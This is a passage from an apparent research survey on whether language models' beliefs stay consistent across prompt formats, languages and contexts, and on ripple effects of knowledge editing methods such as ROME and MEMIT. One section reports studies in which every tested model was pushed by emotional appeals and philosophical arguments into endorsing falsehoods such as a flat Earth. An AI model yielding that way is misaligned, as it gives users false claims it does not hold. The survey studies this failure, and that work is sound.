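The results so far could mean that the models learned some of these facts only weakly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, ruled this out for one kind of failure. They used two copies of a small model, one trained on capitals only in the form "The capital of X is Y" and the other trained on them in five forms, including questions and commands. They then gave both copies identical training on new, invented capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". Both copies completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. Given "- Capital of X:", a form that neither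 had been trained on, the five-form copy was right 97.7% of the time and the one-form copy was never right. Training the one-form copy four times longer on the invented capitals didn't help.

The model had the fact even when a prompt failed to elicit it. When the researchers took the activations from just before the answer in a successful prompt and put them into a failing one, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on a successful prompt from 99.7% to 2.3%. The researchers also shifted these activations during training without changing the text, which raised later accuracy from 2.4% to 94.3% on a form that had almost always failed.

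The result depended on the last few words before the answer. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage before the request made no difference, so "context" here means something narrower than a whole situation.

In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence in tiny networks trained on artificial text, where patterns of filler words signalled which kind of fact came next. Without the filler, the networks recalled almost nothing, even when examples in the prompt made it clear what to supply (for example, "Niagara Falls, Canada; Colosseum, Italy; Parthenon" should be followed by "Greece"). After fine-tuning on such examples for half of the subjects, the networks could answer for the other half too, because they had learned a new way to reach facts they already had.

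Large models are trained on so many forms of request that a change in wording alone may rarely prevent recall. Calderon and colleagues compared two phrasings of their questions and found no significant difference in any of the 13 models. Recall across less similar formats and across languages needs separate tests.

### When a correction misses the old belief

If a fact becomes tied to the cues under which a model learned it, a correction should become tied to its own cues too, though this is an inference that none of these experiments tested directly. Suppose a model learned a falsehood from one kind of text, and its developers later train it on the truth in another kind. The new training makes the true answer more likely after the new cues. If the old cues produce sufficiently different activations, the model may still give the false answer after them, and it will then hold contradictory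 beliefs in the two contexts.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight models invented facts and then trained them on the same sentences with new answers. When asked an open question, the models gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked whether a given answer was correct, they often said yes to both the old and the new. This is weaker evidence of contradictory beliefs than it seems, because the new sentences never stated that the old answer was wrong, and some of the facts, such as the cure for a disease, could have two correct answers. Developers could state in the training text that the old answer is false, but models may then learn to reject it only when that statement is present, and later questions won't include it.

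The other study, *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), taught models a way of answering general-knowledge questions in one response format, then fine-tuned them on mathematics problems. The models generally lost more of the earlier behaviour when the mathematics used the same format than when it used a different one. The study tested instruction-following rather than belief, and the effect varied between models. Still, if a change of format can protect earlier behaviour from later training, it might also protect a falsehood that developers want to remove.

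A correction will often carry over between contexts that resemble each other. It is also more likely to carry over in models with a lot of practice at moving between the two forms, like the copy in Jang and colleagues' experiment that had seen five. The risk that it won't carry over is greatest when the correction is trained in one narrow format. For example, if developers fix a wrong drug dose by training a model on questions and answers, and then check the fix with more questions, the model could score perfectly and still write the old dose into a pharmacy's software.

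## Testing whether a model's beliefs agree across contexts

To find out whether a corrected drug dose has reached the pharmacy's software, developers have to ask the model for the dose in a chat, have it write the dose into code, and compare the results. The same method works for any claim. The tester keeps the claim the same, changes one feature of the context, and collects many answers from each version. If the tester changed two features at once, such as language and format, they couldn't tell which one caused a difference.

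The contexts might also differ in whether the model is asked about a claim or has to use it. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), for example, asked models whether they supported or opposed a political position, and separately gave them tasks in which each available action favoured one side.

### Telling a split from noise

Models vary their answers even when the context stays the same, so disagreement between two contexts matters only if it exceeds the disagreement within each. Suppose the tester collects *n* answers in one context and *m* in the other, and that answer *k* comes up *a<sub>k</sub>* times in the first and *b<sub>k</sub>* times in the second. If we pair every answer from one context with every answer from the other, the share of pairs that match is

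*B* = Σ *a<sub>k</sub>b<sub>k</sub>* / (*nm*).

Within the first context, the share of pairs that match is

*W*<sub>1</sub> = Σ *a<sub>k</sub>*(*a<sub>k</sub>* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)),

where subtracting 1 stops an answer from counting as a match for itself. *W*<sub>2</sub> is the same thing for the second context. The gap is then

*G* = (*W*<sub>1</sub> + *W*<sub>2</sub>)/2 − *B*.

*G* is close to 0 if the model answers the same way in both contexts, and exactly 1 if it always gives one answer in the first and always a different one in the second. The numbers below are for three imaginary models that each give a dose 20 times in a chat and 20 times in code.

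| Imaginary model | Chat (50 mg / 5 mg) | Code (50 mg / 5 mg) | Matches between contexts | Matches within contexts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 19 / 1 | 1 / 19 | 9.5% | 90.0% | 80.5 points |
| Noisy | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 50.0% | 47.4% | −2.6 points |
| Settled only in chat | 19 / 1 | 10 / 10 | 50.0% | 68.7% | 18.7 points |

The noisy model and the one settled only in chat both have 50% agreement between contexts, and they differ only in their agreement within contexts. To check that the gap *G* isn't luck, the tester can shuffle the 40 answers between the two contexts many times and recompute *G* each time. A real split should give a larger gap than nearly all of the shuffles.

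Even a gap that passes this check may mean little, because almost any added text shifts a model's answers. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models sometimes changed their stated opinions when the added text was just their own earlier answer. So the tester needs a control context that differs from the original only in ways that shouldn't matter, and should take a gap seriously only if it is clearly larger than the control's.

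Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, built a measure from such controls. They put irrelevant sentences in front of a question, such as one about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They took 30 answers with the added sentences and 30 without, and computed a distance between the two sets. (When answers can only match or not match, the square of this distance is twice the gap above.) Answers that shifted less were more likely to be right. Averaged over 16 models, this measure ranked a right answer above a wrong one 91.7% of the time on arithmetic problems, compared with 86.1% for agreement among repeated answers to an unchanged prompt. On high school statistics the figure was only 59.7%, where guessing would give 50%, so in some subjects models apparently often give wrong answers that stay stable.

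### Facts tied to one language

Language is easy to vary because translating a question doesn't change the correct answer. But a model may have learned a famous fact separately in dozens of languages, in which case its answers will agree even if no knowledge has transferred between them. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. For example, it is well known in Germany that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt, but there is little about this online in other languages. The study tested eight models on 384 such questions in all 12 languages.

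Gemini 2.0 Pro had the best overall score, answering correctly in both the original language and the test language just over 41% of the time. When it answered correctly in the original language, it also did so in the test language 65% of the time. Together, these figures imply that it knew about 64% of the facts in their original language. The writing system mattered a lot. Every fact it knew in German carried over to Indonesian, an unrelated language that also uses Latin letters, but only 23.5% of those it knew in Portuguese carried over to Japanese.

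Larger models knew more of the facts but weren't much better at carrying them over to other contexts. Among seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, going from 14 billion to 72 billion parameters raised the share of facts that carried over by only about 7 percentage points.

Goldman and colleagues also tried giving hints to a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling it to use what it knew from other languages barely helped, raising its overall score from 34.5% to 35.3%. Naming the right language raised it to 41.4%, and adding the title of the article raised it to 47.4%. When the prompt included the article itself in its original language, the model scored 94.3%. It had little trouble translating a fact in its prompt, so it mostly struggled to recall the fact from its weights. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones that reason before they answer may well do better.

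A model that knows a fact in one language may fail to recall it in another, or may hold a contrary belief there, which is more worrying. Suppose a model correctly names the actor Meister when asked in German. If it names a different actor each time you ask in Hindi, it has no settled belief in Hindi, whereas if it names the same wrong actor every time, it has a contrary belief. *ECLeKTic*'s scores don't distinguish these cases, but checking whether the Hindi answers agree with each other would.

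Agreement across languages can mislead too, because a model may store the same fact separately in each language. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) tested models with 7 billion weights on about 35,000 facts in 13 languages. On average, the models answered correctly on 42.5% of the facts in at least one language, 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% in a typical one. The researchers then altered a model's weights to make it give a false answer in one language, and checked whether it gave the same answer in the others. When BLOOM, a model designed for many languages, answered correctly in one language, it also did so in a language with a different script 36% of the time, but an altered fact carried over to such a language only 8.4% of the time.

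This suggests that many of the matching answers came from separate copies of the fact, like the ones Howe and Wingate found in their artificial languages. Methods for altering weights are imprecise, so some alterations may have missed a copy that the languages share. Still, a tester who finds that a model gives the same answers in English and Russian can't assume that correcting an answer in English will also correct it in Russian.

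### Facts a model can complete but not give as answers

A model can also give a fact correctly in one format but not in another, even in the same language. Calderon and colleagues, whose results on reversed questions came up earlier, designed their study mainly to measure this. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article up to the point where the fact appears, then having it either complete the sentence or answer a question. They tested whether it could recall the fact by asking four short questions without the article, two in each direction. They sampled eight answers to each question, and a model passed if it got more than half right.

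GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts by this standard, but they couldn't recall 26 to 34% of the facts without reasoning first. Reasoning reduced that share to 11 or 12%.

These figures exaggerate the effect of format, because the standard for recall is much stricter. A model has to pass only one of two tasks to count as having stored a fact, but it has to pass all four questions to count as recalling it. If a model passed every test 90% of the time, regardless of format, and its passes were independent, it would appear to have stored 99% of the facts and to recall only 66% of them. Real passes aren't independent, so the distortion is smaller. We can avoid most of it by looking only at questions in the original direction, where GPT-5 still failed on about 17% of the facts it had stored.

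Gemini 3 Pro stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often. It had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Perhaps a short question contains too few cues to bring back an obscure fact, while a hundred words of the original article contain enough.

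As with languages, a wrong answer in one format may reflect a contrary belief or just a failure to recall the fact. The forced-choice test for ignorance can help distinguish the two here too, if the options are the right answer and the model's own wrong one, because a model that only failed to recall the fact will often recognize it.

### Checks that need no answer key

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes testing whether a model's answers are consistent with each other when we can't check whether they are correct. For example, we can't yet check a forecast about 2035, but the probability that more than half of the US Senate will be women that year and the probability that half or fewer will be must add up to 100%. If a model gives 40% and 75%, at least one of its answers is wrong, even though we can't tell which.

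For an event *A*, they measured violations of this negation rule by |Pr(*A*) + Pr(not *A*) − 1|. They also checked that rewording a question didn't change the forecast, and that conditional forecasts obeyed Bayes' rule, with the violation

√|Pr(*A* | *B*) Pr(*B*) − Pr(*B* | *A*) Pr(*A*)|.

The researchers called a violation strong if it was above 0.2. GPT-4 strongly violated the negation rule in 10.9% of cases, the rewording rule in 12.5% and Bayes' rule in 58.8%. The last figure isn't comparable with the others, because the Bayes score is the square root of the mismatch, so a mismatch of only 0.04 counts as strong. To see how much was noise, they also asked exactly the same question four times. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

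The method also works on systems that are better than any human judge. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far above human level. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to who is winning, but in some of them it changed the program's estimate of a player's chances by as much as 69%. Such cases were rare. On a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), the evaluation changed by more than 0.5 on fewer than one in a thousand of the transformed boards. Letting the program search eight times as many positions, which makes it a stronger player, reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6 but did not eliminate them.

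Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the approach to ten rules and gave them a common unit. They treat a model's probabilities as betting prices. If the prices are inconsistent, someone can place bets that make a profit whatever happens, and the size of the violation is the largest profit that person can guarantee. For a model that gives probability *p* to an event and *q* to its negation, the violation is

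*V* = −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.6, their sum is off by 0.1 and *V* is about 0.01, the threshold for failing the check. If *p* is 0.89 and *q* is 0.01, the sum is off by the same amount, but *V* is about 0.057. The higher value seems right, since a 1% risk is very different in practice from an 11% risk. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the rewording checks on questions from prediction markets.

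Passing these checks is a better sign of accuracy for some rules than for others. Models that followed the rule for conditional probabilities, Pr(*A*) Pr(*B* | *A*) = Pr(*A* and *B*), also tended to forecast well, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation and rewording checks perfectly.

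In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found that a newer forecaster, built on GPT-5.1 with access to news searches, still broke the negation rule, as well as rules for sets of outcomes whose probabilities must add up to 1 and for events that imply each other. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Adjusting the forecasts mathematically until they obeyed every rule improved the score by only 2.8%. Having a language model reconcile them without training for the task also removed every violation, but made the score 4% worse. The best results came from a model that Yuan and colleagues trained to read the forecaster's reasoning on all the related questions. It reduced violations by 82 to 90% and improved the Brier score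 by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% when they withheld the reasoning. Making a model's answers agree is therefore easy, but most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from working out why they disagreed.

Training a model for accuracy can also make it more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for forecasting outcomes correctly and found that it violated fewer of Paleka's rules, though nobody had trained it on them. This makes sense because true probabilities obey all the rules, so the closer a model's forecasts get to them, the less those forecasts can contradict each other.

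More favourably, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models were very consistent in the probabilities they gave to different outcomes of the same event. It may be easier for a model to give consistent answers when it considers the outcomes together. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) can test this because it asks for the same set of probabilities in separate chats and then together in one. A model that is consistent only within a single chat could hold incompatible beliefs in different conversations without any single user noticing.

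### When the context should change the answer

The contexts described so far contain nothing that should change the model's beliefs. Real conversations include arguments, corrections and pressure, and a good test has to distinguish the ones that justify a change from the ones that don't.

*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) studied how models respond to pressure that comes without evidence. The models at first rejected five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 5. The researchers then appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model trained on text can't really know anything, and used the model's own concessions against it. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, and found a way to make every one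 of them give in.

DeepSeek Reasoner, for instance, agreed that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable and stop hiding behind its training data. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted this kind of appeal and gave in only after longer philosophical arguments.

Sokol and colleagues counted a model as having "given in" if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement in at least one of five runs. The study therefore shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. It also doesn't show that people would do better, because no humans were put through the same conversations.

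It also recorded only what the models asserted, and a model might be going along with the user. GPT-4o described how horizons and sunsets would work on a flat Earth, but it could have been pretending. Under the operational definition, we would also need to know what the model does with the claim. In the same conversation, a tester could ask the model to plan the shortest flight from Santiago to Sydney, which would cross the far south on a round Earth but not on the usual flat-Earth map.

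*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested evidence and pressure separately, using puzzles where every message has an exact correct response. In one puzzle, the model has a list of possible rules and sees sets of three numbers, each labelled as fitting the hidden rule or not. After each message, it has to name all the rules that are still possible.

A simplified version has two candidate rules, "the numbers ascend" and "the numbers add up to more than 10". If the model learns that 1, 2, 3 fits, only the first rule is left. Learning that 2, 3, 4 also fits shouldn't change the model's answer, and if it does, the researchers call that a *failed stay*. If the tester instead corrects the first label and says that 1, 2, 3 doesn't fit, the model should switch to the other rule, and not switching is a *failed update*. The tester might also add irrelevant pressure,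 such as an authority figure insisting on the wrong rule. If the pressure turns a correct answer into a wrong one, that is a *failed isolation*.

Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, had a failed stay in 47% of these puzzles, a failed update in 60% and a failed isolation in 83.7%. One failure in three attempts counted as failing the puzzle, so a model that goes wrong in 30% of attempts would fail about 66% of puzzles if the attempts were independent. Larger models did better but still made many mistakes. In a pilot study that added irrelevant material to the puzzles, the error rate was 20% for GPT-5.2 and 31.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and appeals to authority reduced accuracy the most.

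Telling the models to track the evidence carefully didn't reliably help, but training did. Xu and colleagues rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for correct answers on the number puzzles, without showing it irrelevant pressure. On a different set of puzzles about faulty circuits, its rate of failed isolation fell from 95.4% to 34.9%. They also noticed a small inconsistency between formats, where untrained models sometimes put a correct hypothesis first when asked to rank all the possibilities but left it out when asked to list the ones that were still possible.

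Outside puzzles, it is harder to tell evidence from pressure. A doctor's word is good evidence about a drug, so training a model to ignore everyone who claims authority would make it worse. When a model changes its answer after a user objects, the tester therefore has to judge whether the objection justified the change.

### Choosing which contexts to compare

All of these tests depend on the tester picking the right contexts. Even a crude grid of 12 languages, 10 formats, 10 tasks and 10 assigned roles has 12,000 combinations, and collecting 20 answers from each would mean 240,000 answers about a single claim. The grid also leaves out the documents and earlier conversation that a context can contain. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, the last few words before the answer were enough to determine whether a model recalled a fact.

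Guided searches can find more inconsistencies than random testing. Fluri and colleagues used an algorithm that bred chess positions to draw inconsistent evaluations from Leela, and it found up to nine times as many severe failures as random positions did. They also tested a model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact in the case rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions.

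But a search covers only the kinds of change its designers include, such as new positions or new wordings. Even millions of rewordings of physics problems might not reveal that the gravity model rejects its false law when someone asks it to criticise an essay.

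## What happens to connected facts when one fact is edited

Researchers can change one of a model's beliefs and see what else changes, instead of searching for a context in which the model contradicts itself. If a model comes to believe that the Space Needle is in Paris, it should also say that the Space Needle is in France and stop recommending it to visitors to Seattle. If it does neither, the new belief is isolated from its other beliefs. Researchers call a deliberate change like this a *knowledge edit* and its consequences for other facts *ripple effects*.

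### Writing a fact into the weights

The best-known editing methods change a model's weights directly. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves a fact. Each layer of the model has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately.

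The researchers ran the model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first time, it predicted "Seattle". The second time, they added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. The third time, they kept the noise but restored one activation from the first run, to see how much of the lost probability came back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the MLPs' contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that once the model has processed the whole name, the MLPs in its middle layers retrieve stored information about the subject.

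Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the last weight matrix *W* of one of these MLPs as a store of keys and values. A key *k* is the list of numbers that enters the matrix when the model reads a name. The value *v* = *Wk* is the list that comes out, and it carries what the model recalls about the subject. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Find the key. Place "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts and average the numbers that enter *W* at the last token of the name. Call the result *k*<sub>∗</sub>.
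2. Find the new value. Search for a list of numbers *v*<sub>∗</sub> that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output, but hardly changes how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix so that *k*<sub>∗</sub> returns *v*<sub>∗</sub>, while other keys return values as close as possible to their old ones.

The third step has an exact solution:

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>∗</sub>)<sup>T</sup>, where Λ = (*v*<sub>∗</sub> − *Wk*<sub>∗</sub>) / ((*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>∗</sub>)<sup>T</sup>*k*<sub>∗</sub>).

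Here *Ŵ* is the new matrix, and <sup>T</sup> turns a column of numbers into a row. *C* = *KK*<sup>T</sup>, where the columns of *K* are keys that Meng and colleagues collected by running the model on Wikipedia text. Λ is the difference between the new value and the old one, divided by a number that sets the scale. The update is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have.

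Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*<sub>∗</sub> gives exactly *v*<sub>∗</sub>. For any other key *k*, the output changes by

*Ŵk* − *Wk* = *r* · (*v*<sub>∗</sub> − *Wk*<sub>∗</sub>), where *r* = (*k*<sub>∗</sub><sup>T</sup>*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*) / (*k*<sub>∗</sub><sup>T</sup>*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>∗</sub>).

The number *r* measures how much the two keys overlap. If another landmark's key has an *r* of 0.2, that landmark gets a fifth of the push towards Paris. If *r* is 0, the edit doesn't affect it. So the edit's effect on other facts depends on how similar their keys are, regardless of what follows logically from the new fact.

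ROME did well on the tests of the time. Meng and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts, and the false answer became more likely than the true one in practically every case and for 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects, the model favored the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine, so the edit affected more than the statement it targeted.

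But the edits work in only one direction, much like facts in the reversal curse. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs its own edit. Meng and colleagues didn't study numerical beliefs, but a narrow exception like 222 + 222 = 555 would need this kind of mechanism, a change tied to one key.

ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, calculates a joint update for a whole batch of keys and values and spreads it over several neighbouring layers. A later method, AlphaEdit, adds a safeguard, which Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. Let *K*<sub>0</sub> hold the keys of knowledge that should survive, and let *P* be a projection that removes every direction those keys use,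 so that *PK*<sub>0</sub> = 0. If the editor only allows updates of the form Δ*P*, then

(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*<sub>0</sub> = *WK*<sub>0</sub>,

and all the protected keys return the same values as before. This protects only the keys in *K*<sub>0</sub>, and it does nothing to update the implications of the new fact. (Slocum and colleagues found that the beliefs AlphaEdit implants are shallow.)

### A new sibling for Prince

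Meng and colleagues tested the edited fact, rewordings of it, and similar facts that should stay the same. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) argued that tests should also cover what follows from the new fact, and built a benchmark called RippleEdits that applies six criteria. In their main example, an edit makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of the musician Prince.

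| Criterion | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | The answer now includes Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | The answer now includes Carminowe, because Prince founded it |
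| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe, because this is another name for Prince |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

The benchmark has 2,000 edits that add recent facts from Wikidata, a public database, and 2,000 that replace a true fact with a false one. Half of the false facts are about subjects with very popular Wikipedia pages. Each edit comes with roughly 19 to 27 questions.

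Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and an older method called MEND on models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights. They counted only edits that succeeded and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. Average scores ranged from 38% to 66%. The models got at least 86.8% right on aliases in every setting but did much worse on most other criteria. When ROME was used to edit GPT-J, the logical generalization score was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and only 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on what is true of a famous person.

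Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights with ROME. The researchers put a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before each question, without changing the weights. On average, this beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. GPT-3 averaged between 78% and 90% on the three groups of edits. However, it got only about a third of the logical generalization questions right for recent and popular facts, partly because it often answered that it didn't know. These models are long out of date, but the comparison still shows that a model could work out many implications of a fact in its prompt that it missed when ROME wrote the same kind of fact into its weights.

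Another benchmark from 2023, MQuAKE, asks questions that take two, three or four steps. A three-step question might ask which currency you need at the Space Needle after an edit has moved it to Paris. The model has to get from the Space Needle to Paris, then to France, then to the euro. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), which tries to improve this kind of reasoning, edited models do worse as the number of steps grows. Some decline is inevitable, because a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will answer about 64% of two-step questions and 41% of four-step ones correctly if its errors are independent. To show that an edited fact is isolated, a tester would need to compare the model's accuracy on questions that depend on that fact with its accuracy on questions about unedited facts that take the same number of steps.

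The way ROME works suggests one reason why edited models can fail on indirect questions. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain the name "Prince", so the model may never produce the key that the edit targets, or may identify the founder as Prince only in a layer after the edited one.

### Isolated beliefs and damaged neighbours

A low score on RippleEdits can mean that the model didn't update facts that follow from the edit. For example, it might name Carminowe as Prince's sibling but not Prince as Carminowe's, which leaves the edited belief isolated. A low score can also mean that the edit damaged facts it should have left alone, such as who Prince's mother is. This damage is a problem for anyone using the edited model, but it isn't compartmentalization.

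Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers for each of several combinations of model and editing method. With ROME, only 20.5 to 27% of these were the model's old answer. The rest were new wrong answers or responses like "unknown". Damage therefore seems to be the bigger problem, though these figures may understate how often old answers persist. For some questions, such as the one about Prince's mother, the old answer is still correct, so a wrong answer can't be the old one. If the samples included many such questions, old answers made up a larger share of the failed implications than the figures suggest.

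Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, ran the benchmark on somewhat newer models. They used MEMIT to make 100 edits about popular subjects, one at a time. Of these, 44 succeeded in Llama 3 8B and 99 in Qwen2.5 7B. For the successful edits, logical generalization was 19% in Llama and 6% in Qwen, and compositionality I was 45% and 39%. Relation specificity was 65% and 41%, so the edits often damaged other facts about the same subject. Both models answered every question about aliases and preservation correctly. These are still small models from 2024, and the far more capable models of 2026 may score differently.

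Scores that leave out failed edits can also mislead. Park and Jo edited two diffusion language models as well, which start with a row of masked tokens and fill them in rather than writing from left to right. In one of these, LLaDA, an improved version of MEMIT raised the number of successful edits from 18 to 58, while logical generalization fell from 33% to 14%. The average probably fell because the improved method also succeeded with harder facts, not because it made the new beliefs more isolated. For the nine facts that both methods edited successfully, the score was 33% with either method.

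One way to make implications follow is to edit them too. In *ChainEdit* (2025), Dong, Shen and colleagues searched Wikidata for rules such as "the first lady of the United States is the spouse of the president", and kept the ones that the model judged to be generally true. For each edit, they used the rules to find related facts that should change, asked the model to fill in any missing details, and then edited everything together. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. (LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights.)

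| Method | Edits that took hold, alone | Edits that took hold, with implied facts | Logical generalization, alone | Logical generalization, with implied facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.8% | 90.0% | 18.6% | 58.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 98.9% | 100.0% | 19.2% | 65.5% |
| LoRA | 100.0% | 99.9% | 23.7% | 65.7% |

This is a big improvement, but it doesn't show that the model spreads a new belief to its consequences, because the editor identified many of those consequences and inserted them. Even then, more than a third of the logical generalization questions came out wrong. (Some of those failures may be unfair. If a test assumes that a university is in one city and the model thinks it is in another, the model can reason correctly from the edit and still get the "wrong" answer.)

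Editing the implied facts doesn't prevent damage either. Huang and colleagues measured both problems in GPT-J with five editing methods. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did, but the edited models also lost 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. With AlphaEdit, they lost 71.2%, despite its safeguard. Losses were more common when a fact's key was close to the edited fact's key, as the formula for *r* predicts, though this is only a correlation.

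The amount of damage is uncertain. For MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, Park and Jo's preservation score was 100%, while Dong and colleagues' was 31.2%. The studies may have used different rules for which questions to count, but neither study explains such a large gap.

### Predicting how far the damage spreads

If damage depends on how a model represents facts, we might be able to predict it before making an edit. An earlier method called GradSim compares the gradients of two facts, meaning the directions in which training on each fact would push the weights. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, proposed a cheaper method, CLaRE, which compares activations instead. Let *h*<sub>i</sub> be the model's activations for fact *i*, taken at the last token of its subject in a single middle layer. The predicted entanglement of two facts is the cosine of the angle between their activations,

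CLaRE(*i*, *j*) = *h*<sub>i</sub> · *h*<sub>j</sub> / (|*h*<sub>i</sub>| |*h*<sub>j</sub>|),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. (The actual formula also adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

The researchers tested this on 1,000 pairs of facts in each of three models, editing one fact in each pair and measuring how much the model's output for the other changed. Across five editing methods, the rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes was 0.70 to 0.92 for CLaRE and 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. This is strong evidence that edits spread through shared representations, including to facts on unrelated topics. However, the researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of changes, which makes a high correlation easier to get than with random pairs. They also measured the size of the change rather than whether an answer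 became wrong, so an editor can use CLaRE to choose which facts to check, but not to predict whether the model will get them wrong.

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, studied damage from *unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge from a model rather than replace it. They took models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous biology, and tested them on 352,961 questions about Wikipedia topics at different distances from the forgotten ones. For a target topic *c*, the ripple effect at distance *x* is the average loss of accuracy,

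*R*(*x*) = average of [accuracy before − accuracy after] over topics at distance *x* from *c*.

If anthrax is the topic to be unlearned, a close topic would be anthrax weaponization, and a distant one might be a list of years in politics. For most of the eight unlearning methods tested on Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell most on topics close to the target and less on more distant ones. Two methods, TAR and GradDiff, caused large losses at every distance. For each of two other methods, the curve of accuracy against distance looked nearly the same across all the model families tested, so the pattern of damage seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

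The models also did much better on new questions close to the target than on the original test questions about dangerous biology. An evaluator who used only the original questions could conclude that a model had lost knowledge it still had. Some of this gap may come from how the new questions were written, since 44% of their right answers are option C, and a model that knew nothing could score well above 25% by favouring C. Still, the gap fits a familiar pattern in which the change affects the questions used to define the target much more than other questions about the same subject.

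### Edits with no right answer

All these tests assume that we know what should change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that we often don't. Suppose we edit a model to believe that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are from the same country. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the edit doesn't determine which. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, they could live in many other places. And if the Moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told everyone it was rock.

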